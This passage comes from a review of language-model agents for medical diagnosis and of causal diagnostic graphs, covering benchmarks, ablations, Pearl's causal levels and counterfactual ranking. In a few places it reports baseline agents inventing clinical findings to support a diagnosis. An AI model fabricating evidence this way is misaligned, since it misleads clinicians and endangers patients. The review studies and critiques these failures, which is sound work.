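number of supporting evidence nodes ≥ η

P₁ and P₂ are the confidence scores of the two leading hypotheses. The required gap δ prevents the program from choosing the top hypothesis when the second scores almost as high, and the minimum η prevents it from choosing one with a low score. If the top hypothesis meets both thresholds, the physician agent either accepts it as specific enough to be the final diagnosis or divides it into narrower hypotheses at the next level.

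The program backtracks when new evidence undermines a broader hypothesis on which the current one depends. If "spinal infection" falls behind another hypothesis at the same level, the program deletes everything below that level, including the specific infections it was considering, and continues from the hypothesis that now ranks highest.

Luo and colleagues describe a case in which doctors might suspect an infected vertebra, but the MRI was negative. A simpler agent invented a finding of bone marrow swelling to support that diagnosis. Graph of States marked spinal infection as refuted and considered autoimmune inflammation of the blood vessels instead. It then asked for the wrong tests, used up its budget and could name only a general category of disease.

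The rules determine which hypothesis to investigate, but the language model chooses the test. Focusing on the leading hypothesis is also different from looking for the largest information gain. For example, breathlessness supports both a pulmonary embolism and a collapsed lung, so it could count towards η without helping to distinguish them. The gap δ should reveal this problem, but it depends on confidence scores that the language model sets.

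### What the test of Graph of States measured

Luo and colleagues tested agents on published cases from leading medical journals. The agents, which all ran on GPT-5.1, saw only the patient's complaint and the physical examination, and had to request laboratory results, scans and other tests. Another language model judged whether the final diagnosis matched the published one.

| Version | Exact matches in 138 cases | Cost per case |
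|---|---|---|
| Graph of States | 31.9% | $0.12 |
| Best baseline, several agents searching many lines of reasoning | 23.2% | $0.73 |
| Plain single agent | 21.0% | $0.03 |
| Graph of States without a focus | 19.6% | $0.14 |
| With structured text instead of the graph | 18.1% | $0.15 |
| Without the graph | 12.3% | $0.12 |
| Without the state machine | 12.3% | $0.17 |

The full program beat the best baseline by 12 cases. The lead may be larger, because a clinical researcher who scored the answers by hand gave the program 39.9% and the baseline 26.1%. The automatic judge was also unreliable. When it scored ten answers five times each, its scores for four of them varied.

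The lower half of the table is harder to interpret. Accuracy falls from 31.9% to 12.3% without the graph, and Luo and colleagues conclude that the graph is indispensable. But a plain single agent, which also has no graph and could make only five requests, reached 21.0%. Removing the graph evidently broke something that the remaining parts needed, so the ablation partly measures the effect of that damage. Even the version with structured text, which is the fairest comparison, did worse than the plain agent. The results show that the parts work well together, but not how much a graph would add to an agent designed to work without one.

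The choice of cases could also have introduced some bias. Luo and colleagues started with 150 and removed 12 that they considered faulty. In explaining two of the removals, they mention that Graph of States had given a reasonable answer that differed from the official one. If all 12 counted as failures, Graph of States would score 29.3%, so the exclusions can't explain most of its lead unless the baselines did unusually well on those cases.

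The most common fault in the program's remaining failures was choosing the wrong action, such as a test irrelevant to the hypothesis. This occurred in 55.9% of them, though the figure also includes failures from a second experiment, on faults in computer systems. The program never invented evidence in the failures that Luo and colleagues examined, whereas the baselines did so in 22.2% of theirs. The structure keeps invented evidence out of the record, but choosing a good test takes medical knowledge that the graph doesn't contain.

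### Evidence not gathered and evidence ignored

Looking for more findings helps only if the agent lacks the ones it needs. Dai, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *CDEG*, examined 117 wrong diagnoses by an agent based on Gemini 3 Flash, which had worked through 200 hospital cases by asking questions and requesting results. GPT-5.5 sorted the errors by what the agent knew when it answered:

| State of the evidence | Errors | Share |
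|---|---|---|
| The agent had not gathered the deciding evidence | 59 | 50.4% |
| The agent had the deciding evidence but didn't use it properly | 44 | 37.6% |
| The evidence pointed in different directions | 14 | 12.0% |

More thought would not have fixed the 59 errors in the top row, because the agent did not have enough evidence to reach the correct diagnosis. In the 44 errors in the middle row, it had enough evidence, so more tests would not have helped. This split is approximate because GPT-5.5 knew the correct diagnosis when it judged whether the evidence was enough, and evidence tends to look more decisive in hindsight.

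CDEG, the Counterfactual Diagnostic Evidence Graph, is meant to help with both kinds of error. Dai and colleagues had two Gemini models attempt each of 573 other cases four times in all. They then paired each failed attempt with the most similar successful attempt at the same case, if the two were similar enough, and compared the evidence. For an invented example, suppose that one attempt at the young man's case correctly ends in "embolism" and another wrongly ends in "collapsed lung":

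- If only the successful attempt uncovered the old clot, the clot is a candidate for *missing* evidence.
- If both attempts uncovered it, it is a candidate for *ignored* evidence.
- If only the failed attempt uncovered the relative's collapsed lung, that is a candidate for *blocking* evidence, which argues against changing the diagnosis to embolism.

GPT-5.5 then compared the two diagnoses before and after Dai and colleagues added each candidate or, if it was evidence that had been ignored, pointed it out. They kept a candidate only if it reversed GPT-5.5's preference regardless of which diagnosis came first in the prompt, and 692 of the 2,271 candidates passed. The resulting graph links evidence to diagnoses and to the action used to obtain it, such as a particular blood test. Another 270 edges represent revisions from one diagnosis to another.

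During a new case, the program looks for a revision for which the agent has already seen more than 60% of the evidence. If the agent has found evidence that blocks the revision, the program does nothing. Otherwise, it recommends an action to obtain the missing evidence. If no more evidence can be obtained and the agent is about to give the diagnosis that the graph would revise, the program prompts the agent to reconsider the evidence it has.

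CDEG labels each piece of evidence as present, absent or uncertain, and the agent's instructions forbid treating a pending or unavailable result as normal. When the program recommends a test, it also instructs the agent not to assume what the result will be.

Dai and colleagues tested four models on the 200 hospital cases and on 107 exam-style cases from another source. CDEG raised accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, and the agents needed only about one more step per case. Gemini 3 Flash improved the most, from 41.5% to 53.0% on the hospital cases. CDEG corrected 39 of its wrong diagnoses but made 16 of its correct ones wrong. In one comparison, with Claude Sonnet 5 on the hospital cases, showing the agent a similar solved case worked slightly better than CDEG.

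Further tests with Gemini 3 Flash show where the gain came from:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 41.5% |
| Recommends missing evidence only | 43.5% |
| Asks for reconsideration only | 47.5% |
| Both | 53.0% |
| Both, but with unchecked candidates in the graph | 43.5% |
| Lessons from past cases as plain text | 48.5% |

A graph of unchecked candidates did worse than plain text, so checking the evidence mattered more than storing it in a graph.

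Recommending missing evidence did surprisingly little by itself, given that half of the errors came from evidence the agent hadn't gathered. The 60% rule may partly explain this. If a revision has two pieces of evidence and the agent has seen one, the share is 50%, so the program recommends nothing. It can recommend a missing item only for revisions with at least three pieces of evidence. With 692 links between evidence and diagnoses for 270 revisions, many revisions probably have fewer than three.

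### Asking about the wrong candidates

A question that separates two diseases is wasted if the patient has neither. Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues (2026), in *MeDxAgent*, measured how much this matters with 4,421 written cases and a simulated patient. After each answer, their program lists its three most likely diagnoses. At some point it starts to choose questions that distinguish between those three, and Sanghvi and colleagues varied when. Their agent ran on GPT-4o and had up to 20 turns:

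| When the agent starts to compare its top three | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Turn 2 | 34.7% |
| Turn 5 | 50.4% |
| Turn 10 | 52.8% |
| Never | 51.7% |

Starting at turn 2 scored 17 points lower than never doing it. By then the agent knew little more than the patient's age, sex and main complaint, so its three candidate diagnoses were often wrong, and its questions kept it choosing among them. Expected information gain has the same weakness, because the calculation covers only the diseases on the list. A program can avoid this by keeping some probability for "none of these" and by asking broad questions first.

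Sanghvi and colleagues also added an agent that lists the most important missing findings. By itself, it lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 50.6%, even though its questions drew more informative answers. They suspect confirmation bias, in which the agent looked for details that fitted its leading diagnosis and so gathered detailed evidence for the wrong disease. In the full program, which also summarises the conversation and gets suggestions from ten simulated physicians and a knowledge graph, including the agent raised accuracy from 55.5% to 57.4%. A model given the entire case at the start scored 66.8%.

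One version of the summary sorts the conversation into fields such as symptoms present, medical history and test results. It raised accuracy from 52.8% to 54.6%, about the same as the 54.9% reached with a summary in ordinary paragraphs.

The simulated patient answers "I don't know" to anything that the written case doesn't mention, which happened in 58% of the full program's turns. A real patient would usually know whether they had a headache, so the simulation turns many findings that would be absent in a consultation into missing ones. This probably makes questions about symptoms look less useful than they are. Test results have a different problem, because an agent that finds a biopsy result also learns that a doctor thought a biopsy was necessary.

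A graph can widen the list of candidates before the agent asks its question. Won, Kook and Jo (2026), in *Thinking Like a Doctor*, built one from textbook decision trees, with 338 diseases and 3,935 edges to symptoms, causes and risk factors. Their program starts from the two diseases that a trained model considers most likely and follows the edges outwards in three steps:

1. It collects the symptoms, causes and risk factors of the two diseases.
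2. It adds other diseases that share any of these, unless the model considers them too improbable.
3. It collects the symptoms, causes and risk factors of the added diseases.

A language model receives this part of the graph as sentences and outputs either a question or a diagnosis. By the end of the conversation, the two starting diseases included 26% of the correct diagnoses, while the expanded part of the graph contained 56%.

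Won and colleagues tested the program on 275 emergency patients, played by a language model that described their symptoms vaguely. GPT-4.1 mini ranked 14.2% of the correct diagnoses first without the graph and 24.3% with the full method. The full method also took nearly twice as many turns (14.1 instead of 7.5), so some of the improvement may come from asking more questions. A much smaller model, trained on simulated consultations that used the graph, reached 25.0% in 6.9 turns. These scores are low partly because the program could only talk to the patient and couldn't order tests.

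Four physicians who played patients in 20 conversations rated the program's questions 4.25 out of 5 for resembling a real consultation, but 3.5 for being necessary. They noted that it sometimes neglected warning signs of serious disease. The graph's edges provide no basis for prioritizing questions about these signs, because they represent which findings go with a disease, not how dangerous it would be to miss it.

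Dai and colleagues also list DocCHA, a system for online consultations from 2025, among recent attempts to improve how agents choose questions and tests.

### When to stop asking

An agent also has to decide when no remaining question is worth its cost. Zeng, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *EviDx*, take this decision partly away from the language model. When the model wants to give its diagnosis, a separate program checks two conditions:

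H < τ_H

sections of the record opened / sections available > τ_V

H is the entropy of the probabilities the model reports for its candidates. The thresholds τ_H and τ_V become easier to meet as the case goes on. If either condition fails, the model must continue. The second condition is there because a model can report high confidence before it has looked at much of the record.

In one case of intestinal bleeding, a small model tried to stop after a misleading negative scan. The program blocked it because its entropy was 1.16 bits, above the limit of 1.15, and it had opened too little of the record. The model then reviewed more of the record and, on its second attempt, correctly diagnosed a Meckel's diverticulum (a pouch in the small intestine that some people are born with).

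Zeng and colleagues compared versions with and without this check on 100 cases from each of three collections. For the four large models, the check raised the share of correct free-text diagnoses by two to six percentage points in all twelve comparisons. With 100 cases, any one of these differences could easily be due to chance, but all twelve would rarely go the same way by chance.

The two conditions are still crude. The program could let a model stop when two diseases were equally likely, because the entropy would be 1 bit, which is below the limit of 1.15. The second condition counts sections regardless of their relevance, so a model could satisfy it by reading the family history of a patient who needs a scan. A rule based on expected gain would instead depend on whether any available test is likely to change the diagnosis or the treatment.

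### Do language models recognise which evidence matters?

To choose a question well, a language model has to predict how each possible answer would change the diagnosis. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested an easier skill, recognising the value of findings the model has already received. Feng and colleagues divided 1,050 published cases into single findings, about 26 per case, and revealed them one at a time. After each finding, the model could wait or make a final choice from ten diagnoses. Three other language models had marked the point at which the evidence first singled out the correct diagnosis, and Feng and colleagues kept only cases on which all three agreed.

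Seven models were tested with and without extended reasoning, in which the model writes out its thoughts before it responds. Without it, they answered too soon, before the marked point, in 25% to 99% of cases. With it, they did so in 94% to 99.7%, and six of the seven became less accurate. Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy, for example, fell from 72.9% to 36.8%.

When models did reach the marked point, they gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 70% to 86%, so lack of medical knowledge was not the main cause. Making a model wait until the marked point raised its accuracy by 30 to 48 percentage points in cases where it had originally answered too soon.

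The order of the findings also mattered, although it shouldn't affect a diagnosis based on the same facts. When Feng and colleagues shuffled the findings that came before the marked point, between 29% and 53% of the outcomes changed. An agent that asks questions also sets the order in which it learns the answers, so two agents could gather the same findings and reach different diagnoses because one asked about fever first.

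Using an external program to control the model reduced these problems. In the program Feng and colleagues built, one call to the model proposes a diagnosis, a second checks whether the evidence supports it over competing diagnoses, and ordinary code confirms that each quoted finding appears in the record. The program also supplies notes on which findings separate easily confused diseases, drawn from other published cases. Accuracy rose by 12 to 51 points across five models, and shuffling the findings changed fewer than 5% of the diagnoses. Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most, mostly because the program fixed the opposite problem, the model's failure to give any answer in 60% of cases.

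The study presented the findings in a set order, so it tested when models stop, not which question they would ask. It still gives a reason for caution about leaving that choice entirely to the model, because a model that misjudges a finding it is given may well misjudge one it has to imagine. It would be safer for the model to suggest questions and interpret the patient's replies while a program with stored frequencies ranks the questions by expected gain and cost. None of these studies compared the questions a model picked with those such a calculation would pick. Researchers could do this with artificial patients drawn from a network like QMR-DT, where every probability is known.

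## In what sense are these graphs causal?

Ordering a scan tells a doctor more about the patient without changing the disease, whereas giving a drug may change it. A graph can be good enough for choosing scans and still lead to wrong predictions about drugs, so calling it "causal" means little unless we know which questions it can be used to answer.

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into three levels. With a model that can be used to answer questions at one level, we can also answer questions at lower levels, but not at higher ones.

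| Level | Pearl's example | What the graph must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? | Probabilities, with arrows in either direction |
| Intervention | If I take aspirin, will my headache be cured? | Arrows that run from cause to effect, including those from common causes |
| Counterfactual | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | Also a rule for how the same person would have responded if a cause had been different |

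### What each level requires

For questions about association, a graph with arrows from symptoms to diseases can give the same answers as one with arrows from diseases to symptoms, but the causal direction, from disease to symptom, is more convenient. *A Backwards View for Assessment* (2013) points out that two effects of one disease may be independent once the disease is known, but reversing the arrows generally makes them dependent. The frequencies on causal arrows also tend to vary less from patient to patient, as with INTERNIST-1's ratings.

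Questions about interventions use Pearl's do-operator. The expression do(aspirin) means that someone takes aspirin because an experimenter decided it, whatever would normally have led them to take it. In the graph, this removes all arrows into "aspirin". An invented example shows why this matters:

| | Mild headaches | Severe headaches |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all headaches | 50% | 50% |
| Share in which people take aspirin | 20% | 80% |
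| Gone within an hour with aspirin | 90% | 50% |
| Gone within an hour without aspirin | 80% | 30% |

Aspirin helps with both kinds of headache. But only 58% of people who take it recover within an hour, compared with 70% of those who don't, because people mostly take it for severe headaches. To find the effect of the aspirin, one has to average over all headaches, not just the ones people chose to treat:

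P(recovery | do(aspirin)) = Σ P(recovery | aspirin, severity) × P(severity)

This gives 70% with aspirin and 55% without it. The calculation is possible only if the graph has a node for severity, with arrows to both aspirin and recovery. As Pearl notes, no amount of observational data alone can answer such questions.

Even a perfect experiment leaves the third question open. Suppose a trial finds the same recovery rates, 70% with aspirin and 55% without, and one participant took aspirin and recovered. If aspirin never prevents a recovery, then 55 of every 70 people who recovered with it would have recovered anyway, and the probability that this person needed it is 15/70, or 21%. If aspirin helps some people recover and prevents it in others, the same rates are consistent with any probability from 21% to 64%. *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (2026)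 explains that, in general, data can determine an exact answer if we assume a cause only ever pushes the outcome in one direction, but otherwise may give only a range.

Noisy-OR networks make this assumption, because in them a disease can produce a symptom but never prevent one. QMR-DT therefore already contains what a program needs to answer counterfactual questions, to the extent that its arrows and numbers are right. Its developers used it only to answer questions about association, such as how probable each disease is given the findings.

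### The most probable disease and the cause of the symptoms

*Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2020) argues that association is the wrong level for diagnosis. Its example is an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema, a lung disease, is common in elderly smokers, so this patient may well have it, but it is unlikely to have caused these symptoms. A good doctor would suggest something like angina, chest pain from poor blood flow to the heart.

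Richens and colleagues define diagnosis as finding the diseases that are most likely to be *causing* the patient's symptoms. They set three requirements for a score that ranks diseases this way:

- The score of a disease should rise in proportion to the probability that the patient has it.
- A disease that can't cause any of the patient's symptoms should score zero.
- Diseases that explain more of the symptoms should score higher.

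The posterior probability meets only the first requirement. Richens and colleagues propose two scores that meet all three. Expected disablement is the expected number of present symptoms that would disappear if the disease were cured and nothing else changed. Expected sufficiency is the expected number of these symptoms that would remain if every other possible cause were removed.

An invented version of the smoker's case, with chest pain as the only symptom, shows how the rankings can differ. Suppose that 40% of such patients have emphysema, which causes chest pain with a link strength of 0.05. Another 10%, independently, have angina, with a link strength of 0.6. The leak is 0.1, for strained muscles and other causes outside the network. The probability of chest pain is then:

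1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.05) × (1 − 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.171

With a single symptom, the expected sufficiency of a disease is the probability that the patient has the disease and it produced the symptom, divided by the total probability of the symptom. For angina, that is 0.1 × 0.6 / 0.171, or about 0.35. Expected disablement also requires that nothing else produced the pain, since curing angina wouldn't stop the pain of a patient who had also strained a muscle. Multiplying by the probabilities that the leak (0.9) and emphysema (0.98) did not produce the pain gives 0.31.

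| | Emphysema | Angina |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Expected sufficiency | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Expected disablement | 0.10 | 0.31 |

The patient is more likely to have emphysema than angina, but angina is three times as likely to have caused the pain. A doctor would want the posterior when deciding whom to screen for lung disease and the counterfactual scores when deciding how to treat the pain.

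### How the three states enter the calculation

Only present symptoms add to the two scores, since an absent symptom has no cause to find. But absent symptoms still affect the scores by changing the disease probabilities. Suppose the smoker's record also lists long-standing breathlessness as absent. Emphysema causes this symptom with a link strength of 0.8, and angina never causes it. The posterior probability of emphysema falls from 0.46 to 0.15 and its expected sufficiency from 0.12 to 0.04, and both rankings now put angina first.

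Richens and colleagues first remove missing symptoms from the network, as QMR-DT does, so these symptoms have no effect on the result. Their method therefore also assumes that the lack of a record for a symptom is uninformative.

To calculate a counterfactual directly, a program works in three steps. It uses the evidence to update the probabilities of all the chance factors in the network, such as whether this patient's angina happened to cause pain. It then changes the disease, and finally it works out what would have followed. The first step is too slow in a large network, so Richens and colleagues use a twin network, which consists of two copies of the original:

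1. The first copy represents the actual patient, with the recorded findings.
2. The second represents the same patient in the imagined situation, for example with the angina cured.
3. The copies share their chance factors, so a muscle strain that causes pain in one also causes it in the other.
4. The program merges all nodes that the imagined change can't affect.
5. It then calculates ordinary probabilities in the combined network.

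The result is about this patient because the two copies share their chance factors. If they didn't, the second copy would describe a new patient without angina, who might or might not have strained a muscle.

For noisy-OR networks, the calculation reduces to a formula that *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019), an earlier version of the article, describes as a correction to Quickscore. The formula has one term for every subset of the present symptoms, so each additional present symptom still doubles the number of terms.

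### The comparison with 44 doctors

Richens and colleagues tested the scores on 1,671 written cases. A doctor wrote each case to represent a typical patient with a particular disease, and several other doctors checked it. The disease network had three layers (risk factors, diseases and symptoms), and doctors and epidemiologists had supplied its numbers without using the cases. The posterior and the counterfactual scores used the same network, so any difference between them came from the ranking alone.

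Another 44 doctors each diagnosed at least 50 of the cases, and 159 on average. They could list as many diseases as they liked, and listed 2.58 on average. For each case, the programs had to give a list of the same length as the doctor's. An answer counted as correct if the list included the true disease.

| Who or what made the list | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 71.40% |
| Posterior probability | 72.52% |
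| Expected disablement | 77.22% |
| Expected sufficiency | 77.26% |

Expected sufficiency outscored 32 of the doctors and tied with one. According to the article's text, 12 doctors did better, but that would bring the total to 45 instead of 44, and the article's table implies 11. Many of these differences were small. At a 95% confidence level, the program was better than 20 doctors and worse than four.

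The counterfactual ranking improved the rest of the list more than the first choice. Its first choice was only 2.5% more accurate than the posterior's, but in lists of more than five diseases, it left out the correct one about 30% less often. It ranked the true disease higher than the posterior did in 24.7% of cases and lower in 1.9%. For very rare diseases, it ranked the true disease higher in 32.9% of cases. A likely explanation is that the posterior fills a list with common diseases that the patient may well have but that have little to do with the complaint, such as the smoker's emphysema.

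Some of this gain might be possible without counterfactuals. A program could discard diseases with no arrow to any present symptom, then rank the rest by their posterior. This would have been a more demanding comparison than the plain posterior.

The choice of cases also favoured the counterfactual scores. The case writers started from a disease and wrote down symptoms that it causes, so the "true disease" was nearly always the cause of the symptoms. Richens and colleagues reasonably chose written cases because the diagnoses in real records are often wrong, but the result may not carry over to patients with several diseases at once. However, the doctors could read notes that the programs did not receive, which favoured the doctors.

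The company that ran the test also had an interest in the outcome. Richens and colleagues first declared no competing interests, then stated in an *Author Correction* (2021) that they were all employees of Babylon Health, a digital health company. The 44 doctors also worked for Babylon, according to the trade publication HTN. Documentation for the code, as copied on the software index Ecosyste.ms, mentions a patent application for the ranking method. The correction added links to public code and to a version of the cases that leaves out details the programs didn't use. Outsiders can use these to check the study's calculations, but only a test with a different disease network and other doctors would show whether the advantage is general.

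Later work on causal attribution suggests where the scores could mislead. *Probability of Root Cause* (2026) argues that a cause's total effect on an outcome doesn't identify the root cause. In Shwe and Cooper's patient, for example, a narrowed heart valve could have raised the blood pressure in the lungs, which could have caused breathlessness. Both conditions would score for the breathlessness under expected disablement, but the scores wouldn't show that the valve came first. Richens and colleagues' network can't represent this case because it has no arrows between diseases.

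*Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (2026) deals with outcomes that two causes produce together. If a symptom appears only when a patient has two diseases at once, neither disease is sufficient on its own, so the expected sufficiency of each is zero. Richens and colleagues recommend expected disablement for such cases, since curing either disease would end the symptom. Noisy-OR, however, assumes that no symptom requires two diseases.

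### Does ECR-Agent climb the three levels?

Chen and colleagues assign one of Pearl's levels to each stage of ECR-Agent's graph reasoning. They classify matching the patient's findings to the stored disease graphs as association, searching for findings that separate the candidates as intervention, and checking for expected findings as a counterfactual. They call this a formal mapping, so comparing it with Pearl's definitions is fair.

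The second stage gathers information without intervening on anything in the patient. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe the pivot findings as a minimal set of interventions, written do(X), that distinguishes two diseases. For the 22-year-old man, the main pivot is his old clot. By Pearl's definition, do(old clot) would mean *giving* him a clot, but ECR-Agent only reads that he had one. Searching PubMed gives the program more information about pulmonary embolism, but neither that nor asking him another question would change anything in the man. In all these cases, the program needs the ordinary probability of a disease given what it has observed.

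Chen and colleagues similarly argue that rival systems that retrieve documents remain at the level of association, because they add context to the prompt without intervening. ECR-Agent turns the documents it retrieves into nodes and edges, which may well help the model use them, but arranging facts in a graph is not an intervention either.

They also cite Richens and colleagues for a proof that the best diagnosis maximises the information gain of interventions, but the theorems in that article are about expected disablement and expected sufficiency.

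The third stage starts from the question of what one should observe if the patient had a given disease. The answer is P(finding | disease), which QMR-DT stores on every arrow and uses at the level of association. A counterfactual in Pearl's sense contradicts something known about the patient. For example, the man has chest pain and low oxygen, but would he still have them if he had no embolism? ECR-Agent cannot calculate an answer because it has no link strengths or chance factors.

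Chen and colleagues write the rule behind the penalty for missing findings as P(s_missing | do(d)) ≈ 0, where d is the disease and s_missing an expected finding that the text lacks. The do-operator adds nothing here, because nobody gives the patient the disease, and the relevant probability is the one for patients who already have it. The value of zero is a bigger problem, because it fits only findings that nearly all patients with the disease have and nearly all notes mention. Peot and Shachter's formulas for silence, with a reporting bias of 5, show how far off it can be. Here q is the share of patients with the disease who have the finding, and P is its reportability:

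| Expected finding | q | P | Probability that the text doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly universal and usually mentioned | 0.99 | 0.95 | 6% |
| In half of patients and usually mentioned | 0.50 | 0.95 | 43% |
| Nearly universal but seldom mentioned | 0.99 | 0.30 | 70% |

Only the first is anywhere near zero.

Chen and colleagues could reply that choosing to look for evidence is an action, even if reading the result is not. That is true, and the choice affects cost and delay, but it changes whether the program has information about a finding, not whether the patient has the finding. They could also say that they meant the levels as an analogy for how doctors first recognise a pattern, then test it, then try to prove themselves wrong. The analogy is reasonable, and the three stages may be useful whatever they are called. Higher accuracy would show that the stages are useful but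 not that they are causal, because a program can improve a great deal while answering only questions of association.

Doctors sometimes intervene to make a diagnosis, for example by giving a drug to see whether the symptoms go away. A version of ECR-Agent that proposed such trials and predicted their results would fit the second level better.

### Three relations behind one edge

Whether a graph can support any causal calculation depends largely on its edges. Graphs for diagnosis often mix three relations between a finding and a disease:

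| Relation | Causal direction | Example | What happens if someone changes the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease causes symptom | Disease to finding | Pneumonia and cough | Suppressing the cough doesn't cure the pneumonia |
| Risk factor raises the probability of disease | Finding to disease | Smoking and emphysema | Stopping smoking lowers the risk |
| Test result indicates disease | Disease to result, through whatever the test measures | Embolism and a low oxygen reading | Replacing a faulty sensor changes only the reading |

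ECR-Agent's "support" edge covers all three. In the man's balance sheet, his old clot and his chest pain are both matched pivots that support pulmonary embolism, although the clot could have led to an embolism and the pain could only be an effect of it. This does little harm in a program that only adds up evidence, because both findings make embolism more likely.

Recording a risk factor as a symptom does harm when a program uses the graph to work out what caused what. In the smoker's example, smoking was part of the reason for the 40% prior. Suppose a graph instead records smoking as a symptom of emphysema, with a link strength of 0.8, a leak of 0.2, and a lower prior that still gives smokers a 40% probability of emphysema. The posterior after chest pain is still 46%, so a doctor who looked only at probabilities would notice nothing. But smoking is now a present symptom that emphysema seems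 to explain, even though emphysema doesn't make people smoke. This raises the expected sufficiency of emphysema from 0.12 to 0.55, above angina's 0.35.

Reversed edges can also change the probabilities through explaining away. If a graph treats an old clot as an effect of embolism, any other condition that could account for the clot makes embolism less likely. Learning that the patient had spent a long time in bed before the clot formed would therefore lower the probability of embolism. In reality, an old clot raises the risk of embolism even when the cause of the clot is known.

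Test results cause a different problem, because several findings can reflect a single symptom. If a graph links three low oxygen readings from the same sensor separately to embolism, expected disablement would count curing the embolism as removing three symptoms instead of one. A graph can avoid this overcounting by giving the patient's actual oxygen level its own node, with arrows from embolism to the oxygen level and from there to each reading.

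### Edges that a model proposes and patient records score

Han, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *No Black Boxes*, present II-KEA, a program that draws arrows between diseases and uses them to predict which diagnoses a patient will receive at the next hospital admission. The language model GPT-4o mini plays three agents, one to gather knowledge, one to build the causal graph and one to make the prediction. For each patient:

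1. The program lists diseases that often follow those the patient has had, according to other patients' records.
2. The knowledge agent searches Wikipedia articles about diseases and summarises the relevant passages.
3. The causal agent proposes a graph of which diseases cause which.
4. The program scores the graph against the records, and the agent uses the score to revise it. They repeat this until the graph hardly changes or a limit is reached.
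5. The prediction agent uses the graph, the summaries and any comments from a clinician to predict the next diagnoses and explain them.

The score is the log-likelihood, which measures how well the graph predicts who has which disease:

score = Σ log P(disease | diseases with arrows to it)

The sum runs over all patients and diseases. This score can show that two diseases are related, but often not which one causes the other. With only two diseases, A and B, both directions fit the data equally well, because P(A) × P(B | A) and P(B) × P(A | B) are equal. A common cause can also lead to a wrong arrow. If smoking causes both emphysema and angina but isn't in the graph, adding an arrow from emphysema to angina improves the score, even though neither disease causes the other. Unlike the statistical part of LLM-CR, the formula also has no penalty for extra arrows.

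The order of diagnoses could help to determine causal direction, but II-KEA uses little of it. Its first step counts disease B as following disease A if B appears at the same admission or the next one, so two diseases diagnosed at the same admission each count as following the other. To compute the score, the program merges all of a patient's admissions, which discards the order. It also enters a 0 for every disease without a diagnosis code, so a disease that nobody looked for counts as absent.

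Treatment can make a harmful condition look protective. Richens and colleagues cite a study of patients admitted to hospital with pneumonia, in which those with asthma were less likely to die because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A graph scored on these records, without a node for treatment, could include an arrow indicating that asthma prevents death from pneumonia.

Han and colleagues tested II-KEA against 11 other methods on MIMIC-IV and its predecessor, MIMIC-III. Its weighted F1 score was the highest on MIMIC-III (28.6%, against 25.4% for the next best) and slightly below the highest on MIMIC-IV (29.9% against 30.2%). Removing the causal agent lowered the scores more than removing the knowledge agent did. The arrows therefore seem to help with prediction, but a false arrow from emphysema to angina would also help, because patients with one are more likely to have the other.

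To find out whether an arrow is causal, Han and colleagues would need evidence from interventions. If the graph has an arrow from high blood pressure to stroke, for example, they could check it against trials in which doctors lowered patients' blood pressure and counted the strokes that followed.

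## Do these graphs make diagnoses more accurate?

A graph can help a program reach the right diagnosis even if it isn't causal in Pearl's sense. The usual test is to run the same language model with and without the graph on cases whose diagnosis is known.

### DDXPlus and MedEinst

Chen and colleagues tested ECR-Agent on MedEinst, whose cases come from DDXPlus, a set of artificial patient records. DDXPlus covers over 1.3 million patients and 49 diseases, with an average of about ten symptoms and three items of medical history per patient (*H-DDx*, 2025). Each record also gives the patient's age, sex, region or recent travel, true disease and differential diagnosis (*DDXPlus*, 2022).

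To build MedEinst, Chen and colleagues chose patients whose true disease and its closest rival had nearly the same probability in DDXPlus, less than half a percentage point apart. A language model turned each record into text and then made an edited copy in three steps:

1. It found a phrase that is typical of the patient's disease but not of the rival.
2. It chose a finding of similar importance from a list of the rival's typical findings.
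3. It rewrote the sentence to contain the new finding and left everything else alone.

The two versions of the young man's case, one with a past collapsed lung and one with a past clot, form one of the 5,383 pairs in MedEinst. MedEinst is named after the Einstellung effect, the tendency to stick with a familiar solution when the problem requires a different one.

Chen and colleagues use three measures:

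- Baseline accuracy is the share of all pairs in which the program diagnoses the original case correctly.
- Robust accuracy is the share of all pairs in which it diagnoses both versions correctly.
- The bias trap rate covers only the pairs whose original the program got right. It is the share of these in which the program gives the edited case the original's diagnosis.

Dividing robust accuracy by baseline accuracy gives a fourth figure, the share of edited cases that the program gets right after solving the original. For Qwen3-32B, the model inside ECR-Agent, this is 11.86 / 40.25, or 29%. Subtracting this share and the trap rate from 100% gives the share in which the program names a third disease. The last three columns of the table give these shares as percentages of the pairs whose original the program solved.

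| Program | Baseline accuracy | Robust accuracy | Edited case correct | Original disease again (trap rate) | Third disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3 | 15.8 | 29.1 | 51.9 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6 | 11.0 | 20.5 | 60.9 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 11.9 | 29.5 | 43.5 | 27.1 |
| MDAgents, on Qwen3-32B | 29.7 | 10.3 | 34.8 | 40.3 | 24.8 |
| ECR-Agent, graph reasoning only | 55.5 | 19.9 | 35.9 | 38.3 | 25.7 |
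| ECR-Agent, with learned experience | 69.5 | 24.2 | 34.8 | 33.8 | 31.4 |

MDAgents is a system in which several copies of a model discuss the case. "Learned experience" means the stored disease graphs and the library of solved cases.

### Where ECR-Agent's gain comes from

ECR-Agent doubled Qwen3-32B's robust accuracy, mostly by solving more of the original cases. It solved 1.73 times as many, and its success rate on the edited versions of the cases it solved was 1.18 times as high, for an overall factor of 2.04 (1.73 × 1.18).

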